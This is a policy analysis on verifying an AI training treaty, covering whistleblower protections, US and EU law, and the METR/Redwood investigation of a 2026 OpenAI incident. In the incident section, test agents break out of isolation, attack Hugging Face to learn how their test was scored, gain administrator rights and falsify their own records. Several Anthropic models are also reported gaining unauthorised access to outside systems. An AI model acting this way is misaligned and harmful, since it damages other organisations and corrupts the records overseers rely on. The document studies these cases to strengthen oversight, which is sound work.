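Article X of the MIRI draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and others who report a violation in good faith. It also covers family members and close associates who are at risk. States must prevent retaliation through dismissal, threats, imprisonment or criminal charges, and confidentiality agreements cannot block a report. The technical body and the member states run channels for anonymous reports, and members offer asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues point out that the NPT gives nuclear informants no comparable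 protection.

An interviewee who reveals a violation would probably qualify as well. One who answers honestly but has no violation to report might not, even if the employer suspects they revealed one. Interviewees therefore need their own protection.

Governments would find the ban on criminal charges against whistleblowers hardest to accept. It would prevent the United States from prosecuting an engineer who told China about a secret American military project that violated the treaty. A government that was already cheating would be unlikely to respect the ban, and under the draft the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. Asylum matters most to a whistleblower facing such a government, because another country grants it.

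Asylum on this scale has precedents. A 1949 US law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but states might have to amend or supplement it to ensure it covers AI whistleblowers.

Rewards are more contentious. Under a US financial law, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports, and they have been paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher sees this programme as a direct model. The MIRI draft leaves rewards out because governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. If the violator were a state that paid no fine, a share of the penalty would also be worth nothing, so a treaty would need fixed payments.

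### Whistleblower laws in late 2026

AI staff can have a lot of money at stake. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A whistleblower paid 10 percent of a fine would recover such a loss only if the fine reached about $20 million.

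The EU has the more complete system. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who work for or with providers of general-purpose models can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission confirms receipt within seven working days and normally reports on its follow-up within three months. This timetable is slow for a forbidden training run that takes 12 days.

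Since August 2, 2026, an EU directive against retaliation has protected employees, contractors and suppliers who make reports about the AI Act. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, warned that some member states might be late in applying it. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says the protection also depends on having a contract under EU law. An engineer in California could therefore send the Commission a report and have no protection against dismissal at home.

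As of August, the United States had no federal whistleblower law specific to AI, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only people who report a breach of law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers warnings about safety only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is protected. The law has nevertheless inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

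In September 2026 New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in May 2025. It would protect employees who reveal a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and reports to a supervisor would also be protected (AIWI, 2026). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found that the bill could leave out external experts hired to test companies' models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

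In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The bill had not become law by early December. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, also has a section on retaliation.

These laws and proposals are meant to protect reports to employers and national authorities. A treaty would need national laws that also protect reports to an international inspectorate, including reports about classified work.

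### If AI systems do the research

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts. If only three people knew about it instead of 20, the chance of a full round of interviews exposing it would fall from 88 to 27 percent on the earlier assumptions. Inspectors would also learn less from scientists and more from the people who bought the chips, connected the power or approved the budget.

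AI systems can leave a much fuller record than human researchers do. Logs can hold each instruction, the code the system wrote, the experiments it ran and the results. METR, an independent evaluation group, read such logs to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done in a 2026 break-in. Software could search millions of entries for signs of forbidden research. Scher notes that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

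Many AI companies already screen the requests their models receive, and Scher expects that they could easily add AI research to the prohibited uses. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers every machine would be much harder. Users could also disguise forbidden work as something harmless.

At declared sites, logs could replace much routine questioning if inspectors held fingerprints of the network traffic. Asking the AI system would add little, because its operator can instruct or train it to conceal the project. Inspectors would still need to ask technicians whether the company has machines missing from the logs. The operator of a hidden site would keep any logs to itself, and inspectors might learn of the site only from someone who had worked there.

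## The 2026 AI agent break-ins: voluntary access and European legal powers

Outsiders normally see a company's AI logs only if the company invites them. One such invitation followed a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a task by itself. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune (2026).

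The investigators needed much the same things as treaty inspectors would, including logs, staff who would talk and time to make sense of both, although the case did not involve a limit on training. They had this access because OpenAI agreed to it. The European Commission has some legal power to require such access.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, for an outside analysis. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the two sides agreed on seven questions on July 29, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

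The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the three investigators back twice, after they noted in their draft reports that the data had gaps.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 285, which OpenAI had selected | The team wrote a first report and asked how OpenAI had put the data together |
| August 5 and 6 | The same set | OpenAI explained that it had searched for signs of the intrusion, and the team noted what this could miss |
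| August 15 and 16 | 1,196 more, with some overlap | OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board |

Each transcript records one agent's reasoning and actions. The team also received an archive of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records and that one agent had been coordinating much of the group's work. The team reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would have left out some of its most important findings.

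The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff retrieved it. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

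An inspectorate could use the same test, which resembles the random checks of serial numbers in a data center. But the test compares two sets of records that both came from the company, so it would not have revealed the loss if someone had removed both an agent's messages and its transcript. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

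They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had compiled the data, and found the researchers forthcoming. None of them was legally required to answer, and the investigators had no mandate to ask who had approved the test or whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

### Evidence that had already changed

Some of the evidence was lost before any outsider arrived. On July 6, after agents had caused an outage and OpenAI had found a security hole, the company switched to a fresh copy of the system the agents were using to communicate, which erased their earlier messages. This was an ordinary repair. OpenAI told the investigators that they were missing no critical steps from the days before it, but without the messages they could not check this. Treaty inspectors would need the right to demand a copy of such messages before a repair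 erases them.

OpenAI collected the message archive on July 20, but the company says agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by July 19, so they could have edited or deleted entries. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. They also found false entries that agents had created in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent. All of these looked like small tests and were easy to spot. A skilful forgery might leave no trace, but if agents had managed one, the investigators would have expected to find some half-successful attempts too.

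The operator here may have been honest while the software it was studying interfered with its logs. Until now, the main worry has been that operators would alter their own logs. Platformer points out that future agents may succeed where these mostly failed, which could make such an incident difficult or impossible to reconstruct. Fingerprints of the network traffic, stored where neither the company nor its agents could reach them, would at least expose later changes to the record.

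There was also too much material for the team to read unaided. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the 1,300 or so averaged five million, they would contain nearly five billion words, which would take one person about 160 years to read full-time. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth about $400,000, and eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, the models could read everything in about 15 minutes.

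The results were often poor, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly deceptive act by one of the attacking agents without making the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators saw no case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

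Inspectors who relied on the inspected company's model would have a worse version of the same problem, because a company with something to hide could train the model to overlook it. Inspectors could instead use another developer's model or run one on their own computers. Either way, the company would have to let its transcripts reach a machine it does not control, or the inspectors would have to bring their machine to the company.

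### Questions outside the agreement

About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The investigators could not run the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done, but they could not test whether the agents would do it again under different conditions.

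OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from its last week. The company has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards and compromised more of its own systems after July 13. The investigation covered neither of these, nor the quality of the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's planned repairs or how training had produced the behaviour.

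OpenAI chose the start date because it believed a model first gained administrator access then, and the end date because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The investigators' data supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit. For events before and after this period, outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

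By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, may enter the site, inspect related records and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts because the board needs their knowledge, but they do not decide which days it may examine.

METR wants a more regular process than an invitation after each incident. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in more depth. Independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

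### What the company may remove

Under the agreement, METR and Redwood could always describe the scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from more than 100 in the private report, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The published report says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

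The wish to be invited again is a less visible influence. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits, but its work depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some decisions during drafting. Their openness is unusual. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would feel this pressure much less.

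METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of voluntary access can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single source, the company's internal version of an August report. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic also supplied extensive other private data.

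| | OpenAI break-in (August) | Anthropic, misalignment (October) | Anthropic, automated research (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcripts, messages and talks with staff | The internal risk report only | The private risk report and extensive other data |
| Company's control over the text | Could redact non-public information | Could redact any part or veto publication | Could redact non-public information |
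| What readers learn about redactions | Whether any important ones remain undescribed | That Anthropic made none | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |

The October review is the clearest example of withheld evidence changing a judgement. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to rate its monitoring as weaker than the published evidence suggested. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had little confidence that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk.

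Readers still cannot examine those examples and have to trust the reviewers, much as governments would have to trust an inspectorate that kept company secrets out of its public findings. Managed access under the chemical treaty similarly lets the host hide some things, but the host must also try to show that they are irrelevant.

In November, with far more data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It added that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Better access did not overturn Anthropic's main conclusion in either review, but both gave outsiders a reason for caution.

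Preparing for an outside review can also reveal things a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests that a partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January.

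The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further cases as serious. An inspectorate could have required Anthropic to explain how it had chosen the first 141,000, which might have exposed the gap sooner, even though it could hardly have read so many transcripts itself.

### What the Commission can demand

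The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission compulsory powers over companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. Four articles of the Act set out these powers, which the Commission has been able to use since August 2, 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that the Act requires, and any further information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Logs and transcripts could fall under "additional information", which would give the Commission a right to records that METR could only ask for. But the company still searches its own records and hands over the result. The article also covers only the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it to obtain matching records from a cloud company.

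The Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a serious risk at EU level. It may ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the work. This could show how a model behaves when conditions change, which METR could not test.

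Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Withdrawal would achieve little against a research model that the company uses only internally, because that model is not on the market.

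Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The same limit applies to breaching the Act, giving a misleading answer and refusing to give the Commission access to the model, so hiding a breach does not lower the maximum fine.

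The Act leaves the details of evaluations, the selection of experts and the company's rights of defence to procedural rules, which the Commission drew up in 2026. Such rules can set out how the powers in the Act are used but cannot add to them.

### Entry, seals and interviews

None of the four articles lets officials enter a building, seal equipment or question an engineer. The EU had already written such powers into another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

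| Power | AI Act, general-purpose models | Digital Services Act, very large services |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Article 91, from the provider | Article 67, also from other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach |
| Examine the technology | Article 92, the model and its source code | Articles 69 and 72, IT systems, databases and algorithms |
| Order a company to keep records | No express power | Article 72 |
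| Interview people | None | Article 68, if they consent; Article 69, staff questioned during an inspection |
| Enter premises | None | Article 69 |
| Seal | None | Article 69, rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires |
| Maximum fine for refusing an inspection or model access | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 1 percent of turnover |
| Maximum fine for a breach | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 6 percent of turnover |

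Under Article 69, officials can copy records on the spot and ask staff to explain them. If a company resists, the member state must help, with the police if necessary, and national law may require a judge's approval first. The seals are meant to stop people from removing papers overnight and could not keep a hall of AI chips switched off for months.

The fines are less well designed. A platform that expects a 6 percent fine for what inspectors would find might prefer to refuse them entry and risk a 1 percent fine. The law partly corrects this with daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, which would take a year to equal the difference between the two fines.

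The Commission cannot simply use the stronger law, the Digital Services Act, against an AI developer. An inspection has to concern a platform's or search engine's duties under the Act, and those do not include keeping research agents inside a test environment. EU officials would also need American consent to enter a building in California, just as American export officers need the host government's consent abroad.

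Article 75 may offer a way around the gap in the AI Act. In the version adopted in 2024, it gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a product safety authority over an AI system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. Those powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. They might let officials visit an EU office of a company that sells a chatbot there, but only to check the chatbot's compliance. The article is therefore a doubtful basis for investigating an unreleased research model in another country.

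Engineers can volunteer information through the Commission's whistleblower channel even when officials cannot summon them, but officials cannot choose who comes forward.

### The research exemption

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into the two companies as soon as that month.

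Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover the tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. OpenAI told METR that the main model in the break-in was a research model it did not intend for production. On this reading, OpenAI broke no duty under the Act, regardless of what its agents did to Hugging Face.

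The Act's text supports several replies, some stronger than others. One is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI had planned a contained test, and an escape from one does not easily fit that definition.

The Commission has a firmer legal basis for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 percent of the attackers, or roughly 35 of the 700 agents. OpenAI had released the model publicly by the time METR reported. If it was already on the EU market in early July, the exclusion for testing before release would not cover its part of the experiment.

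The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its sale or use. If every event before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little effect. This argument looks strongest for a model that later reaches the market, such as Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of which was involved in the fourth Anthropic incident. The argument is weaker for a research model that stays in the laboratory.

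Even that model may have been connected to a product, for instance by generating its training data. METR could not investigate this under its agreement. The Commission could ask under Article 91, and the answer might decide whether the exemption applies. A company that believed it was exempt could refuse to answer and take the dispute to the EU's courts, which would delay the inquiry even if the company lost.

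The Commission might also be unable to fine OpenAI for the break-in itself. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, 20 days before the Commission could start using its powers, and EU law generally bars penalties that did not exist at the time of an act. The Commission could still fine the company for giving a false answer now, or for failing to reduce risks that continued after August 2.

A similar exemption would undermine a treaty that limits training, since a forbidden training run is by definition research and development. The treaty's drafters could instead exempt small experiments, as the MIRI draft does below 10^22 FLOP, regardless of the developer's purpose.

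### Records through a lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, opening another route to the company's records. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result.

If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give relevant evidence to the other. Its lawyers could demand internal messages and logs, question employees under oath and ask to inspect property. They could ask who approved the test and what managers knew, subjects that METR had agreed to leave alone. A judge could order OpenAI to comply and penalise it if it destroyed evidence.

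Discovery is slow, however, and each request must relate to the claims in the suit. OpenAI can ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the process before the public learns much. OpenAI's lawyers would normally attend when employees testify. Discovery also depends on the state already knowing about an incident, so it is a poor way to look for hidden training runs.

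### Auditors the companies hire

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September under which they are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported on December 3. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they know which standards to apply.

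The table compares these auditors with other outside experts. It includes the yearly audits that Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms.

| Experts | Who picks them | What they may see | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | Data that OpenAI supplied, and staff willing to talk | OpenAI, then the public after redactions |
| Evaluators under Article 92 of the AI Act | The Commission | The model and its source code | The Commission |
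| Auditors under the Digital Services Act | The platform, within rules on independence | All relevant data and premises | The platform, which must send the report to the Commission and publish a version |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company | Depends on the contract or later standards | Depends on the contract or later standards |

A voluntary accord gives an auditor no legal right to read logs or question engineers. If the contract also forbids the auditor to speak to the government, a serious finding could stay inside the company. The auditor would have a commercial reason to accept such a clause, because the client can hire someone else next year.

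European platforms also choose and pay their own auditors, but the law limits the conflict of interest. An auditor must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must answer the auditor's questions and cannot withhold the report from the Commission. The American task force could write similar conditions into its standards. An AI treaty could go further by letting the inspectorate assign the auditor and charge the company for the audit.
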